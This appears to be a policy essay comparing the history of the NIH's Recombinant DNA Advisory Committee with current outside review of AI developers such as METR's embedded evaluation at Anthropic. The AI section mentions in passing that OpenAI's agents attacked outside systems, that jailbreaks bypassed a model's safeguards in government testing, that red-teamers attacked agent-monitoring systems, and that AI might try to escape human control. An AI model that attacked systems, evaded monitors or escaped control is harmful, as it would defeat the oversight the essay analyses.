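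## How the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee lost its authority

The RAC had no legal power over companies, and its power over scientists came from NIH grants. Between 1984 and 2019 it lost most of that power, first for experiments that released engineered organisms outdoors and then for gene therapy.

Public trust in the committee held up much better than its authority. When NIH proposed abolishing the RAC in 1996, two-thirds of the people who commented opposed the idea, so a loss of credibility cannot explain the whole decline.

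### Members who were not biologists

The RAC began as a panel of scientists, so critics could fairly say that its members were advising on rules for their own profession. In 1978 NIH reserved at least six of the committee's 25 seats for people with other kinds of expertise. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) traces this idea to Donald Fredrickson and reports that he wanted a third of the original members to be nonscientists. That cannot be true of the original members in 1974, because Fredrickson was not yet NIH's director, but ethicists, theologians and university presidents did later serve.

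The evidence that the new members made the committee more credible is indirect. They took an active part in its work. Patricia King, a lawyer, attacked the voluntary scheme for companies in open debate, and LeRoy Walters, an ethicist, chaired the group that wrote the committee's questions about gene therapy. In 1996, ethicists and consumer groups were among the committee's strongest defenders. But by then the committee had also held open meetings for years, and people may have valued those more than its membership.

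After the reform, nineteen members could still outvote the other six, and NIH could fill those six seats without appointing an ecologist. The lack of a required ecologist began to matter when scientists wanted to release engineered bacteria outdoors.

### The frost experiment

*Pseudomonas syringae*, a bacterium that lives on leaves, makes a protein on which ice crystals form. Without something to start the crystals, water on a plant can stay liquid several degrees below freezing. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California at Berkeley, removed the gene for the protein. They hoped these "ice-minus" bacteria would crowd out the ordinary kind on crops and protect the plants down to about −5°C. Frost cost American agriculture an estimated $1.6 billion a year, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 report *New Developments in Biotechnology*.

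From 1978, NIH's director could grant exceptions to the ban on deliberate releases, and he said he would ask the RAC for clearer standards for granting them. None had appeared by February 1985, when the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reviewed the history in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985). NIH had meanwhile approved field tests of engineered corn in 1981 and of tomato and tobacco plants in April 1983, but technical problems stopped both.

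Lindow and Panopoulos applied in September 1982 to treat potatoes, tomatoes and beans at six sites. At the RAC's October meeting, members asked about the number of sites, the missing information and the possible effects on rainfall. They voted 7–5 in favor, with two abstentions. The director thought the vote was too close and postponed his decision. The scientists cut the plan to one site, the committee approved it 19–0 in April 1983, and the director approved it that June.

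In September 1983 the activist Jeremy Rifkin, his Foundation on Economic Trends and several allies sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a federal agency to study the likely effects of a major action before taking it. The agency can start with a short environmental assessment, but it must write a full impact statement if the assessment finds that the effects may be significant. NIH had written neither for this experiment.

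Judge John Sirica of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia stopped the experiment in May 1984, about a week before it was due to begin, and barred NIH from approving other releases. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), he had only to decide whether NIH had followed the law, and he wrote that nobody in the case was questioning the scientists' wisdom or qualifications.

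The appeals judges were harsher about the review itself. NIH had identified the spread of bacteria as a hazard in its impact statement on the 1976 guidelines, yet the committee's minutes contained only one sentence about it. In that sentence, a reviewer repeated almost word for word the claim in the scientists' application that few living cells would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival. The committee had not considered what the surviving bacteria might do. The court upheld the order against the Berkeley experiment but lifted the wider ban.

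One of the three judges, George MacKinnon, agreed with the result but was more sympathetic to the RAC. Similar bacteria already lived in the area, so he could see why the vote was unanimous. He also pointed out that NIH had invited public comments and Rifkin's group had sent none. The RAC's conclusion was probably right, since the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later examined very similar bacteria in more detail and also found little danger. But the committee could not show how it had reached that conclusion, which is a serious weakness in a body that only gives advice.

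The immediate cause of this defeat was legal. NIH's director had said it was not the RAC's job to decide what environmental law required, and NIH did not do that work itself. The RAC's lack of expertise also contributed, and a House subcommittee reported in February 1984 that both its expertise and its jurisdiction limited its ability to judge environmental hazards. Commerce played little part, because the applicants were university scientists and the plaintiffs were mostly environmental groups.

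The case also showed how little NIH's rules applied to companies. Sirica doubted that he had jurisdiction over experiments that companies submitted voluntarily, so he left NIH free to approve them. For nine months, companies could get approvals from NIH that universities could not.

### Trees on a roof

Advanced Genetic Sciences, a small company in Oakland, California, wanted to sell ice-minus bacteria to farmers. It told EPA of its plans in November 1984, shortly after the agency had announced that it would review small field tests of some microbial pesticides. EPA treated ice-minus as a pesticide and required a permit.

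The EPA (1985) granted the permit that November for a test on 2,400 strawberry plants, on a fifth of an acre surrounded by 15 meters of bare soil. Its review addressed the question the RAC had skipped. The company had submitted data on how far the bacteria would drift, whether they would outcompete the natural kind beyond the plot, and whether they caused disease in plants. Rifkin's foundation sued again and lost. On 6 March 1986, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* that the permit complied with pesticide law.

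In February 1986 it emerged that a year earlier the company's researchers had injected the bacteria into about 50 fruit trees on the roof of its headquarters without telling EPA. A company vice president, John Bedbrook, told a House subcommittee that the researchers had not considered this a field test because the trees could keep the bacteria from escaping, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Should Have Been Notified of Bacteria Test, Official Admits*. He conceded that the company should have notified the agency.

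In March EPA suspended the permit and proposed fines of $20,000. One tree had developed a canker, and the company had left this out of its permit application. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sends biotech industry a warning to obey federal rules* reports that EPA accused the company of having "knowingly falsified" the application. The agency later reduced the fine to $13,000 and changed the charge to failing to describe the testing method in enough detail.

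The $13,000 fine was small even for a struggling company, at about a fifth of 1% of the $6 million in new funding that Advanced Genetic Sciences had needed to stay in business (Los Angeles Times, 1985). The delay probably hurt more. EPA did not reissue the permit until February 1987, and by then Monterey County, where the company had planned its test, had banned such experiments. The company sprayed its strawberries in another county on 24 April 1987, hours after vandals had uprooted many of the plants. Lindow and Panopoulos began their own test five days later, four years after the RAC's unanimous vote. Some analysts thought the controversy had frightened investors away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*.

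The RAC could not have imposed any of these penalties on a company that received no NIH money. But EPA's powers also had gaps. In 1987 Gary Strobel, a plant scientist in Montana, injected engineered bacteria into 14 elms without approval and called it civil disobedience. Because it was his first offense, EPA could only send him a warning letter, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. NIH could sometimes punish an academic more severely through its control of grants, as Martin Cline had discovered.

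### The handover to the agencies

The Coordinated Framework of June 1986 confirmed that EPA, the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would oversee the industry's products. An earlier draft had proposed a central advisory committee to answer scientific questions for all the agencies. That committee might have been a powerful successor to the RAC, but the White House instead chose a committee to coordinate the agencies.

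Commerce mattered at this stage mainly because it brought products. By the mid-1980s companies had bacteria and plants they wanted to test and sell, and the RAC's rules, which were a condition of research grants, could not govern a market. The RAC lost the work to agencies that had their own legal powers, whether or not they used them well.

For a while, RAC review overlapped with review by federal and state regulators. In May 1986, the company Agracetus planted disease-resistant tobacco in Wisconsin, the first authorized outdoor planting of an engineered crop. It had obtained approvals from the RAC, the Department of Agriculture and the state. A company might reasonably have questioned what the RAC's approval added to the other two.

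Some environmentalists came to think the RAC would lose credibility if it tried to keep its industrial role. The National Institutes of Health's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (1990) record a debate over new standards for large-scale production. Rebecca Goldburg of the Environmental Defense Fund objected that the committee was trying to write rules for industry, which was not its job, and was duplicating work under way at EPA. Leonard Post, a committee member, answered that nobody had meant the guidelines to regulate industry, but many companies had adopted them as a code of practice. The chairman recalled that the RAC had historically wanted to stay out of industrial practice.

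### Gene therapy in public

By 1990 the RAC had found a more suitable job. Gene therapy tries to treat a disease by putting genes into a patient's cells. In 1982 a presidential commission called for more ethical oversight of it, and NIH responded in 1984 by setting up what became the RAC's Human Gene Therapy Subcommittee. The following year the subcommittee drafted a guide called "Points to Consider", years before anyone submitted a trial. Around 1990 a researcher at an institution with NIH funding went through these steps:

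1. Answer more than 100 scientific and ethical questions from the guide.
2. Get approval from the institution's own ethics board and biosafety committee.
3. Submit the plan to the subcommittee.
4. Defend it before the full RAC, in an open meeting.
5. Wait for the decision of NIH's director.
6. Get FDA's permission, in a separate and confidential review.

The committee's open meetings let outsiders follow early gene therapy almost as it happened. On 16 October 1990, W. French Anderson told the committee about the first patient in his trial, a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune deficiency. She had received her own modified white blood cells in September and again the day before the meeting, with no apparent side effects. The audience included people from *The Washington Post*, *Science*, an environmental group and several drug companies.

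The RAC's openness created problems for researchers. The first gene-transfer study it approved, in 1988, used genes only to mark cells. The Institute of Medicine reports that the study's investigators delayed its approval because they were reluctant to release safety data they hoped to publish.

As trials multiplied, the committee saw more and more proposals that resembled earlier ones. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) describes how NIH cut back the reviews:

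| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1992 | The subcommittee merges into the RAC, which removes one round of review. |
| 1993 | RAC members can review a treatment for a single patient in writing, between quarterly meetings. |
| 1994 | A few members review routine low-risk trials in writing, and NIH staff approve them. |
| 1995 | Trials without a new disease or a new way of delivering genes need only FDA's approval. |

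Pressure from patients helps explain the 1993 change. In December 1992, after Senator Tom Harkin took up the case of a woman dying of brain cancer, NIH's director, Bernadine Healy, let doctors in San Diego treat her without waiting three months for the RAC's next meeting. The other changes look more like responses to experience and a growing workload.

### The proposal to abolish the committee

On 8 July 1996 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed to end the RAC altogether. FDA would approve gene therapy trials alone, a smaller committee would advise NIH, and occasional conferences would discuss policy. NIH received 71 written comments. Its count shows that many people distinguished between keeping the committee and keeping its power:

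| Group | Abolish the RAC: for–against | End its approval of trials: for–against |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 8–4 | 11–0 |
| Academics | 5–15 | 7–7 |
| Current and former RAC members | 3–10 | 4–5 |
| Private citizens | 4–6 | 2–7 |
| Ethicists | 1–5 | 2–4 |
| Patient groups | 0–6 | 0–2 |
| Consumer groups | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| All comments on the question | 20–41 | 23–24 |

Opinion on the RAC's approval power was almost evenly split overall, but industry was unanimous. NIH's figures for the groups add up to more than its totals, probably because it counted some people twice, though the pattern is still clear. Defenders of the RAC called it an internationally recognized forum that maintained public confidence in gene therapy.

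In November Varmus decided to keep the committee but take away its power to approve trials. Industry had asked for this, but commerce may not have been the cause, since companies were commenting on a plan that NIH had already announced and academics were evenly divided on the same point. It is unclear from the comments whether companies had lobbied for the plan beforehand.

NIH said that its approval of these trials duplicated FDA's. FDA had legal authority over the trials regardless of who paid for them, and NIH did not. Varmus also worried that people took NIH's approval on safety grounds as an endorsement of the science, even though some early trials were poorly designed. Both reasons are convincing as far as safety goes. Opponents replied that FDA did not routinely consider ethics, and that it could ignore the RAC's advice once NIH had no approval to withhold. Patient groups did not support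 the change either, though one might expect them to want faster trials.

The committee accepted its demotion. In December 1996, its members endorsed the overall plan 12–0, with two abstentions, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee; Meeting* (1997). The plan cut the RAC from 25 members to 15, including at least four with knowledge of fields such as law, ethics or public health. The members also voted 16–0 that any three of them should be able to call for a public review of a trial.

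The RAC's members were less bold with FDA. They rejected a motion to ask the agency to report how it had used the RAC's advice, with three votes in favor, seven against and four abstentions. They voted instead that investigators should report back themselves. The RAC lost its approval power in October 1997. Researchers at institutions with NIH funding still had to submit their trials, but the RAC could only discuss them and give advice.

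### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. In September 1999 he volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctors infused a modified cold virus carrying a working gene into the artery that feeds the liver. He had a massive immune reaction and died four days later, on 17 September.

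The RAC approved this trial in 1995, when it could still refuse, so its later loss of that power does not explain the approval. But *The New York Times Magazine* reported in November 1999 that members had worried about sending the virus straight to the liver, and that the researchers had agreed to use a vein elsewhere in the body. FDA later had them switch back to the liver, and nobody told the RAC, which was being reorganized at the time. We cannot know whether the other route would have saved him. A committee with a veto, or one that FDA had to answer, would at least have had the chance to object.

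The investigations found other failures. The FDA concluded that earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions serious enough to halt the trial, and that the researchers had not reported them properly. The consent form the RAC saw mentioned monkeys that had died after a similar treatment, but the form patients signed did not.

The reporting problem went well beyond Pennsylvania. When NIH asked about other trials using the same type of virus, it learned of 691 serious adverse events. Researchers had promptly reported 39 of them (about 6%) to NIH. Many of the events probably came from the patients' diseases, and researchers had reported many of them to FDA, which kept such reports confidential. Without prompt reports to NIH, however, the RAC could not detect patterns or warn anyone about them. NIH required these reports as a condition of funding but had seldom enforced the rule.

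James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had also founded a company, Genovo, which paid for part of the institute's research in return for rights to its discoveries. Wilson and the university both owned shares in Genovo. Wilson denied that money had influenced him, and the shares do not prove that anyone ran the trial differently, but they do show that a trial closely tied to commercial interests could pass every layer of review. In 2005 the university paid the government $517,496 to settle claims over the trial, without admitting wrongdoing.

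The scandal gave the RAC more to do but did not restore its veto. Starting in 2000, NIH held the committee's public reviews before local boards did theirs, so that the boards could use its advice. NIH and FDA agreed to coordinate their reports of adverse events and built a public database of trials. Later, a group of RAC members met quarterly to look for dangers that appeared across several trials and that no single hospital could easily have spotted. Private institutions often submitted trials voluntarily, and an NIH official said in 2013 that very few trials escaped the committee's initial review.

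### The end of the RAC

By then the RAC was publicly reviewing only about 20% of the trials it received, and NIH asked the Institute of Medicine whether even those reviews were still necessary. The institute's committee reported in December 2013 that the RAC had "engendered trust and credibility" by giving the public a focused discussion of the technology. But many of the original fears, such as creating infectious germs or accidentally altering patients' future children, had not come true, and the committee recommended a much smaller role for the RAC.

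The Institute of Medicine recommended a public review only if other bodies could not review a trial adequately and at least one of three further conditions applied:

- The trial used a new genetic material, carrier or delivery method in people for the first time.
- Its safety data came from a new kind of laboratory or animal test whose value nobody had confirmed.
- It carried possible toxic effects that were not widely known and that other reviewers might struggle to judge.

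NIH's director could still select other trials that raised serious social or ethical concerns.

Accumulated experience and duplicated oversight explain this step better than commercialization does. Researchers had carried out hundreds of gene therapy trials, and the field now seemed about as risky as other new fields of medicine, none of which had an extra federal review committee. The institute did not dismiss public review, and it suggested that NIH consider whether other emerging technologies needed something similar.

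NIH adopted the narrower criteria in 2016. Two years later, when FDA had more than 700 active applications for gene therapy research, NIH proposed ending the RAC's reviews of individual trials altogether. The change took effect in April 2019. NIH turned the RAC into the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, which advises the NIH director on emerging biotechnologies. FDA did not replace the RAC's open meetings, so a new gene therapy trial can now begin without public discussion by a federal committee.

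## Outside review of AI developers and what power it has

After October 1997 the RAC could discuss a gene therapy trial but could not refuse it. Outside reviewers of AI developers similarly cannot stop a company from training or releasing a model. Some of them see far more of a company than the RAC ever did, but they do so at the company's invitation.

The table sets the main arrangements beside the RAC as it was before it lost its power to approve trials.

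| Reviewer | Who chooses and pays it | What it sees | Whether it may publish | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAC | NIH | Applications, and occasionally a site | Yes, through open meetings and minutes, except for trade secrets | NIH could refuse approval and withhold grants, but had no hold on companies without NIH money |
| UK and US government institutes | Governments | Models that companies agree to share | Yes, without companies' confidential information | Nothing |
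| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites it, and donors pay | Internal tools, data and staff | Yes, but Anthropic can redact | Nothing |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | No settled rules | Nothing announced |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's nonprofit parent, from its own directors | Company briefings and test results | It keeps its proceedings confidential | A release |
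| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees choose their successors | What the company tells it | No regular reports | Nothing directly, but it elects directors |

### Government testers

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon founded a counterpart inside the Commerce Department. Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs developers' money, but both depend on developers for access to models because no law lets them demand it. They also have no legal power to block a model's release. Both depend on politicians too, and in 2025 the two governments dropped "safety" from their names, which are now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

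In autumn 2024 the two institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards, and in most cases the model gave answers it should have refused. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November.

The institutes deserve credit for publishing an unflattering result. The result gave little reason to hold the model back, since other companies' models had the same weakness. But the public read about it four weeks after the release, so they had no chance to object beforehand.

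### Boards and trusts inside the companies

Since September 2024, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has been able to delay a release until the company addresses the committee's safety concerns, a power that outside reviewers lack. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had OpenAI reaffirm that power when it restructured in October 2025. Soon afterward, the committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that he could not say whether it had ever held anything back, because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the committee objects, or whether it ever does.

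Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power. Its trustees, who own no shares in the company, can elect a majority of its directors, and those directors could replace a reckless chief executive. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Events at OpenAI in November 2023 suggest that such powers can fail in a crisis. The board of its nonprofit parent fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and many of them were about to sell shares in the company. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors never tied the firing to a particular safety decision, so the episode doesn't directly show how a safety veto would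 fare. But they had full legal authority to remove him, and they still could not keep him out once staff and investors opposed them.

### METR publishes a disagreement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has no authority over any developer, but it has publicly disagreed with one. In a February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to automate research dangerously, because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff because the model had maxed out most of the relevant tests.

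In May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the small sample and to how Anthropic framed the questions, and cited its own earlier research finding that people answer such surveys poorly. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully replace researchers.

This is good evidence that METR will criticize a company that gives it access. But Opus 4.6 was already in public use, and the arrangement did not oblige Anthropic to withdraw the model or redo the analysis.

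Companies also have their own reasons to welcome some of METR's work. METR lists two exercises in 2026 in which its staff spent three weeks attacking a company's system for monitoring its AI agents. It ran one at Anthropic in March and the other, with Redwood Research, at OpenAI in October. Both revealed new vulnerabilities. A company can fix the vulnerabilities it learns about, so it gains from the review even if the published summary is embarrassing. It gains much less from a reviewer who thinks a finished model should not be released.

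### What embedded evaluators have reported so far

Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026. He wanted them to report incidents, check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had attacked that summer.

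EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can make them redact sensitive details.

The first major results came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR produced them. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, starting on 12 August, a month before Amodei's public commitment. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

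METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

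Readers can check only part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

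Even so, the public learned something new from the access. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

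The difference matters because Anthropic's conditional promises to delay depend partly on whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though Anthropic still decides whether they had.

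METR has therefore not yet had to tell a company that a model is too dangerous to release. Its disagreements with Anthropic have been about how well the company argued its case and how close its models were to a threshold. Anthropic could accept both criticisms without giving up a product.

### The case against METR's independence

Gyges (2026), a newsletter writer, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some AI lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client company would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

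Gyges is right about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR has been fairly modest about its own role. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

The effect of the social ties is harder to judge. They did not stop METR from publishing its criticism in May, but friendship may affect which questions a reviewer thinks are worth asking, and that is hard to detect from a published review. NIH addressed a similar problem on the RAC by reserving seats for people from other fields. No developer has announced anything comparable for its evaluators.

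METR also has less money than one might expect for its task. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic took in that much about every 14 hours, on average, in the first nine months of that year.

Giving outside evaluators access also carries risks for the developer. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. Still, an evaluator that knows several developers' secrets is an attractive target, and a developer can cite this risk to limit access, whether out of real concern or as an excuse.

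### Who should pay

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic has a very different relationship with Accenture, the consulting company it named on 18 September as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will look for weaknesses in new models by attacking them, assess the models' alignment and test their safeguards.

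Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, although it thinks the money should come from a shared pool or from government. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture would survive without the fee, since even Anthropic's entire $1 billion would come to $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Accenture also sells its clients help with AI, so a harsh finding about Claude could hurt its business.

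Experimental evidence suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally hired and paid its own pollution auditor. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants went on to pollute less.

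The experiment changed several things at once, so pooled payment may not account for all of the improvement. Smoke measurements are also much easier to repeat than measurements of an AI model's intentions. The result still supports Anthropic's view that a company should not pay its evaluator directly.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It consists of a page of terms and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and auditing that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier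 models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
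4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

Large banks organize their risk controls in a similar way, and the design has some merit. A junior engineer's warning is more likely to reach the directors if someone is responsible for passing it on. Getting warnings to the directors had evidently been a problem at OpenAI, where executives had reportedly dismissed safety warnings before the company's agents attacked outside systems.

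But the company still designs the controls. An auditor could truthfully report that they work as intended even if they are too weak for the danger. The auditor's report goes to the company's own directors, so the public may never learn of a serious objection.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and has no penalties. A company that dismissed its auditor would be breaking a promise to the president, but not the law. The signers agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reports.

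### How companies kept earlier pledges

The accord follows an earlier set of voluntary AI commitments to the White House. In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight promises to the Biden administration. These included testing models inside and outside the company before release, protecting unreleased model weights, letting outsiders report vulnerabilities, and helping people recognize AI-generated content. By July 2024 sixteen companies had signed.

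In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the commitments into specific criteria and scored the sixteen companies that had made them on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero.

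These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would score zero, and some secrecy about security is sensible. The study is therefore weak evidence that eleven companies neglected their security. It is much stronger evidence that, two years after companies made a public promise to the White House, outsiders often could not tell whether they had kept it.

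The 2024 Seoul commitments have a similar record. By December 2025, twenty companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, and METR had found them for twelve. A promise to publish a document is among the easiest to check, but almost a year after the deadline for the original signers, eight companies had not clearly kept it and had faced no consequences.

Even companies with frameworks have been late to publish the details. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google called the March version experimental, which shows how a company can technically keep a promise about releases by choosing what it calls a release.

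### What the RAC had and AI reviewers lack

At Anthropic, METR has an important advantage over the RAC, which mostly read what applicants chose to send it. Evaluators working in the company's offices can question engineers, look through internal data and notice what the company left out of its report. The RAC would probably have missed a gap like the one between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report.

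AI reviewers lack three things that the RAC had:

- **Meetings before the decision:** Scientists defended gene therapy trials in front of reporters, competitors and patients before treating anyone. METR has tested some models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but it does so in private and the public reads a summary.
- **Minutes:** The appeals judges in the frost-bacteria case could see how thin the RAC's review was because they could read its minutes. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check how carefully METR weighed the evidence that Anthropic redacted.
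- **A sanction:** NIH could withhold grants. METR can only publish a complaint or leave.

Open meetings would be harder for AI, since a careless remark could help a competitor or someone planning an attack. But the RAC dealt with trade secrets by closing only part of a meeting. A developer could publish its safety argument for a new model a few weeks before release and have its staff and evaluators answer questions about it in public.

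METR has partly made up for the lack of minutes by reviewing redactions. In a March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, METR (2026) read the full text and judged the company's redactions against four criteria. Companies had more control over what METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Several developers let METR examine their best internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and each then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

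The RAC's history suggests that a body can stay credible for a long time without much power, but the RAC built its reputation in public. AI evaluators have to build theirs while a company controls much of the evidence. They may succeed if they keep publishing criticism, though their reputation will then depend on people trusting them to disclose problems that the public cannot see.

### The argument for reviewing first and legislating later

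In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that the talk of auditing and verification is premature. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' claims about this are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She therefore thinks investigators should begin by producing evidence, much as scientists do in a new field. Standards that the whole industry must meet can follow once people agree on the facts.

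On this view, a voluntary reviewer can be useful without any power because it works out what a future inspector should look for. Anthropic takes a similar position in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It expects that third parties with authority over all the leading developers would be the best way to apply the policy's industry-wide recommendations, and suggests that independent bodies could enforce standards by voluntary means in the meantime. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legally requiring audits and embedded evaluators, and presented Anthropic's own arrangements as first steps.

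Biotechnology offers some support for this. Cambridge and several other places built their local laws on the NIH Guidelines, which they could hardly have written from scratch. They could copy the guidelines only because the text was public, down to the containment level for bird DNA. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' report that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also finds widespread doubt about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

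Cotra's remedy is for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods, outside scientists could join the discussion, and everyone could see which evaluators were good. Companies would also find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, but METR's November assessment fell well short of this standard because of Anthropic's redactions. If most of the evidence in later assessments also stays secret, voluntary review will train a few evaluators but give legislators little to write into law.

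### What would show that a reviewer is independent

Criticism that costs the company nothing is weak evidence of independence. Several other observations would be more convincing:

- **An objection before a release:** The evaluator publicly advises against releasing a model, or against continuing a training run, while the company can still change its mind. A year later it still has its access and its funding.
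- **Matching results from differently paid reviewers:** METR and Accenture separately answer the same question about the same model. If the firm that Anthropic pays is regularly the more lenient, payment is probably affecting the answers.
- **A second reader for the redactions:** Someone whom the company did not choose, such as a government institute, reads the full evidence and reports whether it supports the published conclusion.
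- **Few job moves:** Evaluators publish how many of their staff go to work for the companies they review, and how soon. A steady flow would suggest that some reviewers were thinking about their next employer.
- **A refusal that becomes public:** The evaluator asks for a document or an interview, the company says no, and the evaluator reports it by name.

The accord's signers could provide an early test by naming their outside auditors and publishing the contracts. The contracts would show who can dismiss an auditor, on what grounds, and whether the auditor may publicly explain why it left.

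## Whether US regulators of engineered crops were captured

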